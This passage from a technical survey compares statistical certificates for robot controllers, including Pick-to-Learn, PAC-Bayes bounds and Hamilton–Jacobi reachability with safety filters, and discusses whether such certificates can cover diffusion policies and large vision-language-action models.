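Paccagnan and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that classified images of handwritten digits as 0–4 or 5–9. They used 60 separate training sets of 1,000 images each. For each method, they tried several ways of splitting the data and kept the split with the lowest average bound. The table gives the averages at 96.5% confidence.

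| Method | Bound on error rate | Error rate on test images | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 14.3% | 7.2% | 2 min 1 s |
| Training, then an ordinary test | 12.9% | 7.9% | 5 s |
| PAC-Bayes | 17.7% | 8.8% | 4 min 1 s |

Pick-to-Learn did better than PAC-Bayes on both the bound and the true error. The ordinary test had the lowest bound of the three, although it used 70% of the images for training and only 30% for the test. Pick-to-Learn's advantage in this experiment was a slightly more accurate network, because it could draw on all the images. In a second experiment, which fitted a curve to 200 noisy points and did not include PAC-Bayes, Pick-to-Learn had a bound of 17.2%, compared with 25.0% for an ordinary test.

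The bound and the true error differ by seven percentage points because the theorem limits the probability that one more example would change T, and the final policy need not fail on such an example. The example may be selected because an earlier, half-trained policy failed on it badly. *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (2026) concludes that bounds of this type are already tight. If so, better certificates would have to come from smaller training sets T, or from selection rules that pick fewer examples the final policy could have handled without them.

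### Policies that still fail

As described so far, the procedure continues until the policy succeeds in every environment outside T, which may require a very large T. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) allows the procedure to stop earlier and sets k to the size of T plus the number of environments outside T in which the policy still fails.

If the procedure stops with ten environments in T and the policy fails in 80 of the other 990, then k = 90 and the bound is 12.6% at 99% confidence. In the earlier PAC-Bayes example, a single policy chosen from 50 failed in 8% of 1,000 training environments, and the bound on its failure rate was 13.0%. The two bounds are close here because the observed failures account for most of each.

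The same extension helps with graded costs. A designer using Pick-to-Learn could set several cost thresholds and bound the probability of exceeding each one, though δ would have to be divided among them. Veer and Majumdar's drone certificate, by contrast, bounds only the average cost. PAC-Bayes can also bound these probabilities if the designer replaces the graded cost with a 0-1 cost for each threshold. For averages, *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) derives compression bounds that apply directly to real-valued losses.

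### The two methods on the same control problem

Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues compare Pick-to-Learn directly with PAC-Bayes on a small control problem from Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues. A controller with two adjustable numbers must keep one quantity close to zero despite random disturbances. A run fails if its total cost exceeds 4. The PAC-Bayes prior gives equal weight to 10,000 combinations of the two numbers, and the bound covers one controller drawn from the posterior. With 128 training runs, the averages over 10,000 repetitions were as follows.

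| Method | Bound on failure rate | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| PAC-Bayes | 35.3% | 17.9% |

They attribute the result to how each method selects a controller. PAC-Bayes minimises a conservative bound, which keeps the controller from fitting the data as closely, whereas Pick-to-Learn selects using the data alone and computes the bound afterwards. The prior probably matters too. With a uniform prior over 10,000 combinations, the KL divergence term in the bound can be as large as log 10,000, or 9.2, which is a lot with only 128 runs. Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues found that a better-informed prior tightened their bounds on a toy problem.

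The comparison leaves out an ordinary held-out test, which was the strongest competitor on the digits and might have beaten both methods here. If 32 runs were enough to fit the two numbers about equally well, a test on the other 96 would give a bound of about 27%.

Their other experiments are closer to robotics. In one, a simulated drone has to reach a target region while avoiding forbidden zones in gusty wind. With 50 recorded gust sequences, Pick-to-Learn guaranteed a success rate of more than 64% on average, compared with 38% for a method that first builds a model guaranteed to contain the drone's true behaviour, both at a confidence level of 99.2%. However, only the wind varied, not the obstacles or the starting point, and the controller received the drone's exact position and velocity. Veer and Majumdar's drone had to avoid new obstacles using a depth image, so the two guarantees are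 not comparable.

In another experiment, a neural network steers two robots through a narrow opening. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues report only Pick-to-Learn bounds for this task and suggest that PAC-Bayes bounds took too much computation. Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues have since published PAC-Bayes bounds for what appears to be the same task. The two sets of bounds still cannot be compared, because the Pick-to-Learn bounds are on the probability that the cost exceeds 50 and the PAC-Bayes bounds are on the average cost.

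No published study seems to have run both methods on the same task with a robot that acts on camera or depth images. Pick-to-Learn could in principle certify such a policy, and the digit experiment shows that it works with a neural network and images. Computing time may be the main difficulty. Veer and Majumdar's drone prior took 22 hours to train. If Pick-to-Learn added 50 environments to T one at a time and retrained from scratch for that long after each, training would take about 46 days. Starting each round from the previous policy, or adding several environments at once, would shorten this considerably. The guarantee stays the same with the first change and takes a similar form with the second.

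## How do the certificates compare with reachability analysis?

The scenario approach and PAC-Bayes both allow a small share of failures. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis instead tries to rule out failure by computing the states from which a robot can stay safe whatever happens within stated limits. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists automatic aircraft landing and aerial refuelling among the method's uses.

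### A car in front of a wall

A car is d metres from a wall and approaches it at v metres per second. Full braking decelerates the car at 6 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one, and the controller has no information about whether the road is wet. The *failure set* contains every state in which the car touches the wall.

The *value function* V is the closest the car will come to the wall if it brakes as well as it can on the worst allowed road. Stopping from speed v then takes v²/(2 × 4) metres, so

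V(d, v) = d − v²/8.

At 10 m/s the car needs 12.5 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from the wall, it can stop with 7.5 metres to spare, so V is 7.5. At 10 metres, V is −2.5, and on a wet road the car will hit the wall whatever the driver does. A controller can keep the car safe from any state where V is positive.

A *safety filter*, or *shield*, leaves the driver alone until V falls to zero. A driver who coasts at 10 m/s from 20 metres away uses up the spare 7.5 metres in 0.75 seconds, and at that moment the filter applies the brakes fully. On the worst road, d and v²/8 then shrink at the same rate, so V stays at zero until the car stops just short of the wall. (A real filter would act slightly earlier.)

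Most robots have no such formula, so a computer has to find V numerically. With discrete time steps and no disturbances, V satisfies the *safety Bellman equation*, which *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) gives as

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }.

Here h(s) is the present distance to failure and f(s, a) is the next state. The closest approach from now on is the smaller of the present distance and the closest approach from the best next state. The program can start with V = h at every grid point and apply the equation repeatedly until the values converge.

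Disturbances turn the problem into a game, in which the controller maximises V and the disturbance minimises it. Bansal and colleagues let the disturbance respond instantly to the controller's choice. Real gusts don't do that, but the assumption ensures that the guarantee covers the worst possible gust. In continuous time, the central term of the equation is

H = max over controls u, min over disturbances w, of ∇V · f(s, u, w),

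where f is now the rate of change of the state. For the car, ∇V is (1, −v/4) and the rate of change is (−v, −u·w), where u is the pedal position between 0 and 1 and w is the braking strength of the road. The product is −v + v·u·w/4. With the pedal fully down on the worst road it equals zero, which confirms that V stays constant during an emergency stop.

### What a worst-case guarantee requires

The car's guarantee covers every road with a braking strength between 4 and 6 m/s² and every starting state with a positive value. A PAC-Bayes certificate would bound only the average collision rate over random roads, so the driver could not use it to determine whether the car can still stop from 20 metres.

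In return, reachability analysis needs a model of the dynamics and limits on the disturbances. If the road is icy and the brakes achieve only 2 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to stop from 10 m/s and the guarantee no longer applies. The analysis also needs the obstacles' positions. Derajić (2026) explains in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that computing V takes too long for a robot to repeat whenever it observes new surroundings.

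The state must also have few dimensions. With 100 grid points per dimension, the car's two-dimensional state requires 10,000 points, but a six-dimensional state requires a trillion. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) puts the practical limit of grid methods at about five dimensions, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) puts it at six.

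Finally, *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) points out that standard reachability theory assumes the controller knows the true state. A robot with a camera has only images. PAC-Bayes needs only the cost of each rollout, measured on the robot or in a simulator.

### Sim-to-Lab-to-Real

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) combines PAC-Bayes certificates with reachability analysis for a robot that crosses a room to a target. The robot receives colour images and the target's distance and direction, but no map. A *performance policy* steers it towards the target, and a *backup policy* steers it only to avoid collisions.

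A third network, the safety critic, predicts how close the robot will come to an obstacle if it takes action a after observation o and then follows the safest course. Its sign is the reverse of the car's: g is positive inside an obstacle and negative outside, so higher values mean more danger. Training fits the critic to

Q(o, a) = (1 − γ)·g + γ·max{ g, min over next actions a′ of Q(o′, a′) },

where o′ is the next observation and γ is a discount factor. Suppose the robot is 50 cm from an obstacle, so that g = −0.5, and the best value at the next step is −0.3. With γ = 1, Q is −0.3, a closest approach of 30 cm. With γ = 0.8, the value at the start of training, Q is −0.34. Hsu and colleagues raise γ gradually towards 1, so that the critic first learns about imminent collisions and later about more distant ones.

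The shield replaces the performance policy's action with the backup policy's whenever Q exceeds a threshold. A threshold of −0.10 corresponds to a predicted clearance of 10 cm.

1. *Sim*. Both policies learn in randomised simulated rooms, 100 simple ones or 500 with furniture. The performance policy also receives a random code z, and an extra reward encourages different codes to produce different routes. The Gaussian distribution of z is the prior.
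2. *Lab*. The designer freezes both policies, draws new rooms from the target distribution, and adjusts the distribution of z with the shield switched on. The result is the posterior, and these rooms supply the bound.
3. *Real*. The robot enters new rooms, which the theorem assumes come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms.

The Lab stage is meant to take place in a realistic, controlled setting such as a test track. But tight bounds need at least a few hundred Lab environments, so Hsu and colleagues simulated this stage too.

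They tested five kinds of Lab. Three used simple two-metre-square rooms: one like those in Sim, one with faster motion, and one that required the robot to arrive facing a certain way. The other two used furnished rooms, which were crowded in one and realistically laid out in the other. A run succeeds if the robot reaches the target without a collision. The table gives success rates for 1,000 Lab rooms, with certified rates at 99% confidence. The unshielded robot uses an earlier PAC-Bayes method that has no backup policy.

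| Lab | Certified, with shield | True, with shield | Certified, no shield | True, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rooms | 87.6% | 94.5% | 73.5% | 88.6% |
| Faster motion | 82.0% | 88.0% | 77.8% | 84.3% |
| Required heading | 75.7% | 85.1% | 46.8% | 59.0% |
| Crowded rooms | 62.3% | 70.3% | 25.4% | 32.7% |
| Realistic layouts | 70.1% | 78.6% | 29.7% | 36.6% |

Hsu and colleagues state that shielding improved the bounds by 40%. This matches the results for realistic layouts, where the certified success rate rose by 40 percentage points and the certified collision-free rate rose from 30.4% to 70.8%. (Their text gives 36.6% and 78.6% as the bounds on success, but their results table lists these as the true rates.) With faster motion, the gain was only four points.

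The improvement comes from better robot performance rather than a tighter bound. In the realistic layouts, the true success rate rose by 42 points, while the gap between the true and certified rates widened slightly. The unshielded robot is also a weak baseline. Hsu and colleagues found that it did worse in furnished rooms than a single unshielded policy, and they suspect that frequent collisions interfered with its training. SQRL, an earlier method with a different safety critic and no certificate, succeeded in 71.2% of the realistic rooms.

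The shielded robot had 4% to 77% fewer safety violations than earlier safe-learning methods during Lab training, depending on the Lab, and 26% to 54% fewer in testing. The earlier critics learned only from whether a collision occurred, while the reachability critic learns from distances and so can also learn from near misses. It marks a thicker band around each obstacle as dangerous, which gives the robot more room to turn away.

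The hardware trials used a Ghost Spirit four-legged robot in ten real rooms at Princeton University, with three runs in each.

| Method | Certified success | Simulated tests | Successful runs on hardware | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes with shield | 70.1% | 78.6% | 23 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| PAC-Bayes without shield | 29.7% | 36.6% | 13 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| SQRL | None | 71.2% | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

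The shielded robot's three unfinished runs were all in one room, where the backup policy kept steering it away from the centre. With a threshold of −0.05 instead of −0.10, it reached the target in that room. In simulation, however, −0.05 had the lowest success rate of the three thresholds in the realistic layouts, at 67.8%, compared with 78.6% at −0.10 and 76.2% at −0.15.

These trials are encouraging because the policy had to handle real images and furniture, but they do not confirm the certified rate very precisely. Even if the 30 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 23 successes would be about 58% to 90%, and a lead of three runs over SQRL could easily be luck. The researchers also chose rooms similar in difficulty to the simulated layouts, so the rooms were not a random sample.

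According to the paper's abstract, the bound accounts for the expectation over the "worst-case safety in each environment". Here "worst case" means the worst moment of a run, since one collision at any time makes the run a failure. The critic's equation leaves out the worst disturbance. The funnel planners described earlier do allow for it, so they come closer to combining the two guarantees.

### Why a learned value function loses the guarantee

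A shield with an exact value function prevents every collision from a safe start, as long as the model is correct. But the learned shield allowed collisions in about 21% of simulated runs in the realistic layouts.

A small error can cause a crash. If a network overestimates the value by one metre for a car travelling at 10 m/s, the filter starts braking 11.5 metres from the wall, but the car needs 12.5 metres to stop. A low average error doesn't prevent this, because the filter relies on the values at the edge of the safe set, and a driver in a hurry will reach that edge repeatedly.

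The backup policy can also fail, even where a safe action exists. In one simulated run shown by Hsu and colleagues, it avoided the first obstacle but steered the robot towards a wall and could not get it out. Images add another difficulty because a single image can look the same whether the car is moving at 5 or 15 m/s.

One remedy is to raise the filter's threshold. Lin and Bansal describe a correction equal to the highest value that the network assigns to any state from which its policy fails. States above the raised threshold are safe, but finding the exact correction requires checking the whole state space, which the network was meant to make unnecessary.

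Derajić builds part of the guarantee into the network. The network learns only a nonnegative amount to subtract from the present distance to an obstacle, so the value can never exceed that distance. For the car, the correct amount is v²/8. Even when the network is wrong, it can't label a point inside a detected obstacle as safe, although it may still underestimate the stopping distance. The method produces candidate safety functions for systems with up to 13 state variables.

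*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tests another option, a filter that simulates each proposed action, followed by the backup policy's emergency manoeuvre, before allowing the action. For a simulated car that is safe once it has stopped, this restores a provable guarantee, because the filter checks the manoeuvre itself instead of relying on a predicted value.

### Certificates from sampled states

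Lin and Bansal accept that a learned safe set contains mistakes and estimate how many. They draw N random starting states from the set, simulate the learned safety policy from each, and count the k runs that fail. They then use a scenario bound to put an upper limit on the unsafe share of the set, and prove that conformal prediction gives the same result.

The main example has three cars that must not collide, with nine state variables in all. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 starting states led to a failure, so with 90% confidence at least 99.979% of the certified set is safe. Tolerating some failures makes the certified set much larger. Lowering the required safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% raised the certified share of the state space from 0.56 to 0.81.

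They also retrained the network on the simulated outcomes, with a target of 99.99% safety. For a rocket with six state variables, retraining increased the certified share from 0.334 to 0.366. When they added no-go zones, the original network had no certifiable safe set, and the retrained one had a certified share of 0.19.

These percentages describe random starting states of one known system, not new environments, so they aren't directly comparable with the much lower certified success rates of 70% or 93%. Certifying 99.99% safety at their confidence parameter of 10⁻¹⁶ takes about 368,000 runs without a failure. That is practical in simulation, where each run takes little compute, but nobody could scan that many kitchens. The safety percentage is also an average over the set, and the unsafe states may well cluster near the set's edge, where a filter intervenes.

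*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) extends this kind of certificate to changing surroundings. A network takes a map of the detected obstacles and predicts the states from which a wheeled robot can get back to a safe region in time. The method then samples states from the predicted set and simulates a recovery from each. To allow for disturbances, it enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the safe region by the greatest distance a disturbance could push the robot off course. Each certificate therefore covers every allowed disturbance, but only for a stated share of the starting states in one map. The robot needs a new certificate when it detects another obstacle, and its designer must know the robot's dynamics.

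Devonport, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability analysis and Support set Estimation with Christoffel Functions*, use PAC-Bayes theory itself to estimate a *forward reachable set*, which contains the states that a system can reach from given starting conditions. They sample starting states and disturbances, simulate each run, and fit a region to the cloud of final states. The region consists of the points x where

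z(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ z(x) ≤ η.

Here z(x) lists the powers and products of the state variables up to a chosen degree, M is the average of z·zᵀ over the samples with a small constant added to its diagonal, and η is a threshold. The left-hand side, the *inverse Christoffel function*, is small where samples are dense and grows quickly away from them.

The PAC-Bayes analysis treats the region as the centre of a random family of regions. Each random region contains the points where (W·z(x))² ≤ η, and W has a Gaussian prior and a Gaussian posterior. The PAC-Bayes inequality bounds the average probability that a random region misses a new final state. If the central region misses a point, at least 31.7% of the random regions miss it too, so the central region's error is at most 1/0.317, or about 3.15, times the average error. This gives a guarantee for one fixed region, but a looser one than the bound on the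 average, much as derandomised bounds give a looser guarantee for one policy.

The guarantee is that a new run ends inside the region with probability at least 90%, with a confidence parameter of 10⁻⁹. The table shows how many samples are needed under a PAC-Bayes bound and under an older bound based on the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible a class of regions is.

| System | Samples, VC bound | Samples, PAC-Bayes bound |
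|---|---|---|
| Chaotic oscillator | 70,307 | 11,000 |
| Planar quadrotor | 14,587 | 6,000 |
| Road traffic | 70,307 | 10,000 |

PAC-Bayes is more efficient here, but this certificate does not cover a learned policy in a new room. The quadrotor samples vary in initial motion and in thrust and angle commands, and they include no obstacles. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) needs less prior knowledge because it estimates the system's model and calibrates the model's errors on recorded trajectories, but its data also come from runs of one system.

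### Controllers that use a camera

Since 2025, several groups have applied reachability analysis to controllers that act on images. Lin and colleagues fix the controller in advance and treat the camera and the network that interprets its images as a source of bounded error in the estimated state. They then compute the worst case over both that error and the disturbances. If the car's estimate of its distance can be wrong by one metre, a controller that brakes at an estimated 12.5 metres may actually brake at 11.5 and crash, while one that brakes at an estimated 13.5 metres is safe. Their case studies are a rover and a taxiing aircraft that follows the centreline using a camera on its wing.

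They describe this as the first use of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to verify such systems. The guarantee is as strong as the car's, but only if the limit on the perception error holds for every image, including those taken facing a low sun or through a dirty lens. A limit large enough to cover all of them may leave very few states that the analysis can classify as safe.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, use a generative network to relate states and images. They combine it with reachability analysis and statistical bounds that assume no particular distribution, and also train controllers to satisfy the resulting safety test. They tested the method on simulated aircraft landing, simulated lane following and a small physical race car. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based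 Systems* (2025) instead computes reachable sets through a *world model*, a network that predicts what follows from each action. Its four test tasks include braking a simulated car and balancing a pole on a cart.

Other researchers use a world model to build a safety filter. The model compresses each image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a classifier learns to recognise failures from labelled images and reinforcement learning then fits the value function to rollouts that the world model generates. With this method, researchers can define failures that are hard to express as a distance, such as spilling a liquid. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a latent state of 544 numbers, which is far too many to solve for the value function exactly, so its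 filter has the same weakness as any learned value function.

The world model adds its own errors. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that the model can predict false futures in situations unlike its training data. Compressing observations into a latent state can also discard information. If a safe scene and a dangerous one produce the same latent state, the filter must either allow an action in both or refuse it in both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures this overlap and compares three filter designs in a visual navigation task. It calibrates them to the same conformal bound on accepting hazards and counts how often each refuses an action.

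*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the filter's threshold during operation, based on how well the learned values have predicted the next ones. Its theorem bounds the average rate, over time, of actions that the learned value function would class as unsafe. It does not bound collisions, because the value function may be wrong.

To bound the collision rate in new rooms, a designer could treat any of these filters as part of the policy, as Hsu and colleagues did, and run the two together in a random sample of rooms. The filter's mistakes would then count as failures in the certificate, whatever their cause. As with any prior, the designer would have to train the world model and the filter on rooms outside that sample.

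## Can the method certify diffusion policies and other recent controllers?

In principle, the method can certify these controllers, because the theorem needs only the cost of each rollout and does not depend on how the policy works internally. But nobody seems to have published a certified failure rate for a diffusion policy or a large pretrained policy. Recent papers that apply PAC-Bayes theory to control instead bound quantities such as an error in predicting noise, a cost under random disturbances, or the reward collected in one fixed task.

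### A bound on denoising

A *diffusion policy* produces actions by removing noise step by step. Training takes a sequence of demonstrated actions x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε,

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε,

where a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. A network receives the mixture, the step number and the robot's observation, and guesses ε. The *denoising loss* is the average squared error of that guess. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts what the network predicts until a usable sequence of actions remains.

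In PAC-DP, published in July 2026, Yeganegi and colleagues put a Gaussian distribution on the network's weights and apply the PAC-Bayes inequality to this loss. If L̂ is the average loss on N training samples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected loss on new samples is at most

L̂ + √(2·L̂·B/N) + 2B/N, where B = KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ).

They train the network by minimising this expression, but with the divergence scaled down. With a factor of 10⁻⁵, a divergence of one million counts as ten, so the minimised number is no longer an upper bound. They report no certified value. The theorem also assumes independent samples, but thousands of short snippets cut from 140 demonstrations are not all independent. The inequality covers weights drawn at random from the posterior, while the robot runs the posterior's mean weights.

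As a training method, PAC-DP often works well. The table compares it with an ordinary diffusion policy and with one that has random weights but no divergence penalty. Each policy learned from 140 demonstrations, and the success rates come from 1,000 random starting conditions per task.

| Task | Denoising error, ordinary | Denoising error, PAC-DP | Success, ordinary | Success, no penalty | Success, PAC-DP |
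|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.184 | 0.060 | 86.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Lift | 0.175 | 0.036 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Can | 0.106 | 0.021 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Square | 0.093 | 0.038 | 92.0% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| Transport | 0.062 | 0.022 | 76.1% | 76.8% | 70.1% |
| ToolHang | 0.065 | 0.013 | 40.1% | 54.4% | 73.8% |

The gain is large on ToolHang, which requires a long series of fine movements. Yeganegi and colleagues also report gains with very few demonstrations, such as 90.6% against 78.1% with 20 demonstrations on Can. But that figure is the best of several hyperparameter settings. Averaged over all of them, PAC-DP reached 86.8% and the version without the penalty reached 85.9%.

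A real Franka arm then performed four of the tasks and succeeded in all 200 runs. It replayed five precomputed trajectories per task, ten times each, without feedback. The trials therefore show that the arm can carry out the planned motions, but not that the policy can correct itself when something goes wrong.

### Why a low denoising loss does not bound failures

On Square and Transport, PAC-DP cut the denoising error by about 60% but succeeded less often than the ordinary policy. Yeganegi and colleagues expected this could happen, because their objective concerns denoising, not success.

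The loss is an average over situations that the demonstrator reached. A robot that closes its gripper a centimetre too far to the left is soon in a situation that no demonstration contains, and the bound does not cover its predictions there. Even in familiar situations, a policy that makes a serious mistake in 1% of its steps will fail in 63% of 100-step runs if one such mistake ruins the task. The average also weights all moments equally, although an error matters far more as a peg enters a hole than while the arm crosses empty space. Conversely, a policy may predict the demonstrated action badly and still succeed, because it has found another way to do the task.

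A certificate for task failure would have to use the outcomes of whole rollouts in randomly drawn environments, as the earlier robot certificates do. The diffusion policy could supply the prior. Yeganegi and colleagues plan to investigate priors learned from data, which would help tighten the bound, but certifying task failure would also require a different loss.

### Controllers that are stable whatever their parameters

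Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues bound the cost of a whole run, assuming that the designer knows the robot's dynamics exactly. Their runs differ only in the disturbance, such as a push or an error in the starting position.

Their construction makes every candidate controller stable. At each step, the controller computes the disturbance by subtracting the model's predicted state from the observed state. A neural network then turns the history of disturbances into a control input. The combined system is stable if the robot is stable without the network and the network responds to any disturbance of finite energy with an output of finite energy. Some network designs meet the second condition for every setting of their weights, so neither a Gaussian prior over the weights nor any posterior gives probability to an unstable controller.

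To keep the cost between 0 and a limit C, they pass it through a function that flattens out at C. For S recorded disturbance sequences and one controller θ drawn from the posterior Q, with prior P, the bound is

true cost of θ ≤ average cost of θ + [ log( Q(θ)/P(θ) ) + log(1/δ) ]/λ + λC²/(8S).

The terms that do not depend on the controller add up to C·√( log(1/δ)/(2S) ) when λ, the weight of the data in the posterior, is set to its recommended value.

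In the example of two robots in a valley, only the starting positions vary. With 32 recorded starts, the robots collided in about 5% of test runs after ordinary training and in less than 1% with the PAC-Bayes controllers. Stability alone would not have achieved this, because the robots were stable before training and still collided. The certificate doesn't cover these measured collision rates, only the flattened cost, which combines distance from the target, effort and closeness to obstacles. At the 90% confidence level used, the fixed terms in the bound alone come to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the measured cost was between 0.07 and 0.09. The same bound would hold for a cost that counts only collisions, but with the same margin of 19 percentage points.

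They also show how to choose validly among several draws from the posterior. If the designer draws ten controllers and replaces δ with δ/10, the bound holds for all ten at once, so the designer can keep whichever looks best. In their test, the chosen controller's cost was 8% below the average draw and 20% below the worst.

Two papers from 2026 do not require the cost to have an upper limit. *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems* (Luo, Pu and colleagues, 2026) considers a linear system whose parameters are random, like machines from one production line that differ slightly. A new machine is much like a new environment in the robot work. The paper bounds the average quadratic cost over machines and noise, assuming known limits on the parameters. In simulation, its controllers had about the same cost as the optimal ones.

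*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) allows the disturbances in deployment to come from any distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the training distribution. This adds a penalty of ρ times the cost's sensitivity to the disturbance, which can be computed from the system matrices for a linear system with the paper's cost. In a simulation with a deliberate shift in the disturbances, the ordinary bound was false at every sample size and the robust bound held. The designer still has to choose ρ, and a 0-1 cost has no finite sensitivity because it jumps between 0 and 1.

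As with the drone's graded cost, a bound on the average cost would also limit the failure rate if failures had a known minimum cost, but none of these papers reports that minimum.

### Returns in one decision process

Researchers applied PAC-Bayes theory to reinforcement learning before they applied it to robots. Fard and Pineau used it in 2010 to select models from a fixed batch of data. According to Zitouni and colleagues, the early bounds became useless for long tasks. The data required by a 2011 version grew with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, that factor is 100 million, and the bound by Zitouni and colleagues replaces it with a factor of about 100.

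The data come from T runs in which each step depends on the last. The bound accounts for this through the *mixing time* τ, roughly the number of steps the process needs to forget where it started. If no single reward exceeds R, the average return of a policy drawn from the posterior is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than its estimated return minus

R·√( τ·[ KL(P‖P₀) + log(√2/δ) ] / ( T(1 − γ²) ) ).

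Zitouni and colleagues show the certified returns only as curves, but the penalty can be calculated from their settings. With 100 runs, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the penalty is 1.15·R·√τ even if the posterior equals the prior, and the highest possible return is about 99·R. The penalty is therefore at least 12% of the highest possible return for a mixing time of 100 steps, and at least 37% for 1,000 steps. If the divergence between the posterior and the prior is 10, these figures rise to 25% and 80%.

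The older approach, which counts each run as a single data point, gives a penalty of about 16·R under the same conditions. The new bound is tighter only if the mixing time is below about 200 steps. The new bound also depends on an estimate of τ, and if that estimate is too low, the certificate may be false. Zitouni and colleagues guard against this by using several signals and keeping the largest estimate so far. Counting whole runs needs no such estimate, provided the runs start independently.

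All the runs take place in one decision process, so the bound covers new runs of the same task but not new obstacle courses or rooms. Making the room's layout part of the state might extend the bound to new rooms, but it would remove the advantage over counting runs. The layout never changes during a run, so every later state still depends on the starting one, and the mixing time grows to at least the length of the run.

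| Work | What the bound limits | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Yeganegi and colleagues | Denoising loss | Demonstrated actions and added noise |
| Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues | Flattened cost of a run | Disturbances, including starting positions |
| Luo and colleagues | Quadratic cost of a run | System parameters and noise |
| Herceg and Antunes | Cost of a run after a limited shift | Disturbances |
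| Zitouni and colleagues | Discounted return | Starting states and transitions in one task |

### Large pretrained policies

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and return robot actions. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, *G³VLA* (2026) reports an average success rate of 95.9% for the model π₀.₅ and 97.0% for an improved version. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) derives a theoretical limit on how capable and how robust such a model can be at once, but finds it very loose for current models. This limit does not bound the failure rate in new environments.

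The most obvious obstacle to a PAC-Bayes certificate is the number of weights in the policy. OpenVLA has seven billion. If tuning moved each weight by 1% of a prior standard deviation, the KL divergence would be 350,000, and a useful bound would require tens of millions of environments. Keeping the divergence at 10 would limit the average shift to about 0.005% of a standard deviation.

This obstacle disappears if most of the model stays frozen, as the decoder did in the mug-grasping policy of Ren and colleagues. *APT* (2026) describes the usual design as a large pretrained vision-language model that feeds a smaller network, the action expert. A designer could freeze both and randomise only a short latent code. The starting noise in a diffusion policy is similar to such a code. If denoising is deterministic, the noise and the observation determine the actions, so the designer could tune the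 noise distribution without changing the network.

A small adapter (extra weights added to a frozen model) is less certain to work. If an adapter has a million weights and each moves by 1% of a prior standard deviation, the divergence is 50, which is tolerable with 1,000 environments. If each moves by 10%, the divergence rises to 5,000, which is too large. Success also depends on which layers have random weights. On ToolHang, PAC-DP succeeded in up to 85.8% of runs when only the denoising layers were random, but in at most 27.8% when the layers that process observations were random too.

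The safest choice is probably a finite list, such as 50 saved versions of the model. If one of them fails in 4% of 1,000 sampled environments, the KL inverse certifies a failure rate of at most 7.9% with 99% confidence, however many weights the model has. As with Veer and Majumdar's lists, though, tuning can only choose among the versions, not improve them.

Running 50 versions in 1,000 environments takes 50,000 rollouts. At the two and a half minutes per rollout that OpenVLA needed on hardware, this would take almost three months of continuous operation. In simulation, at a minute per rollout, 100 processors would finish in under nine hours. A well-funded laboratory could afford that, so the number of rollouts is a serious obstacle only on real robots.

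Pretraining data are harder to deal with. The prior must not depend on the environments used in the bound, but a model trained on much of the public robot data may already have been trained on them. Suppose it has memorised all 1,000 certification scenes and never fails there, but fails in 30% of new ones. With no further tuning, the divergence is zero and the formula gives a certified failure rate of 0.9%, with no sign in the calculation that anything is wrong. This is a realistic concern, since *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites recent studies in which high task success coexisted with memorisation.

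The model can be trained on other environments from the same distribution, but the environments sampled for the certificate must be new to it. The surest way to achieve this is to draw them after the model's weights are final. A designer could run a scene generator with a fresh random seed, or scan a new random sample of kitchens. A public benchmark would work only if the designer could show that its scenes were absent from the training data.

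The instruction is also part of the environment, because it affects the run from outside the robot. Standard tests often use one fixed wording per task, and *APT* reports that current models perform well on tasks they have seen but struggle with unfamiliar instructions. A certificate for household use would therefore need a random sample of people's real requests, each paired with the room where it was made.

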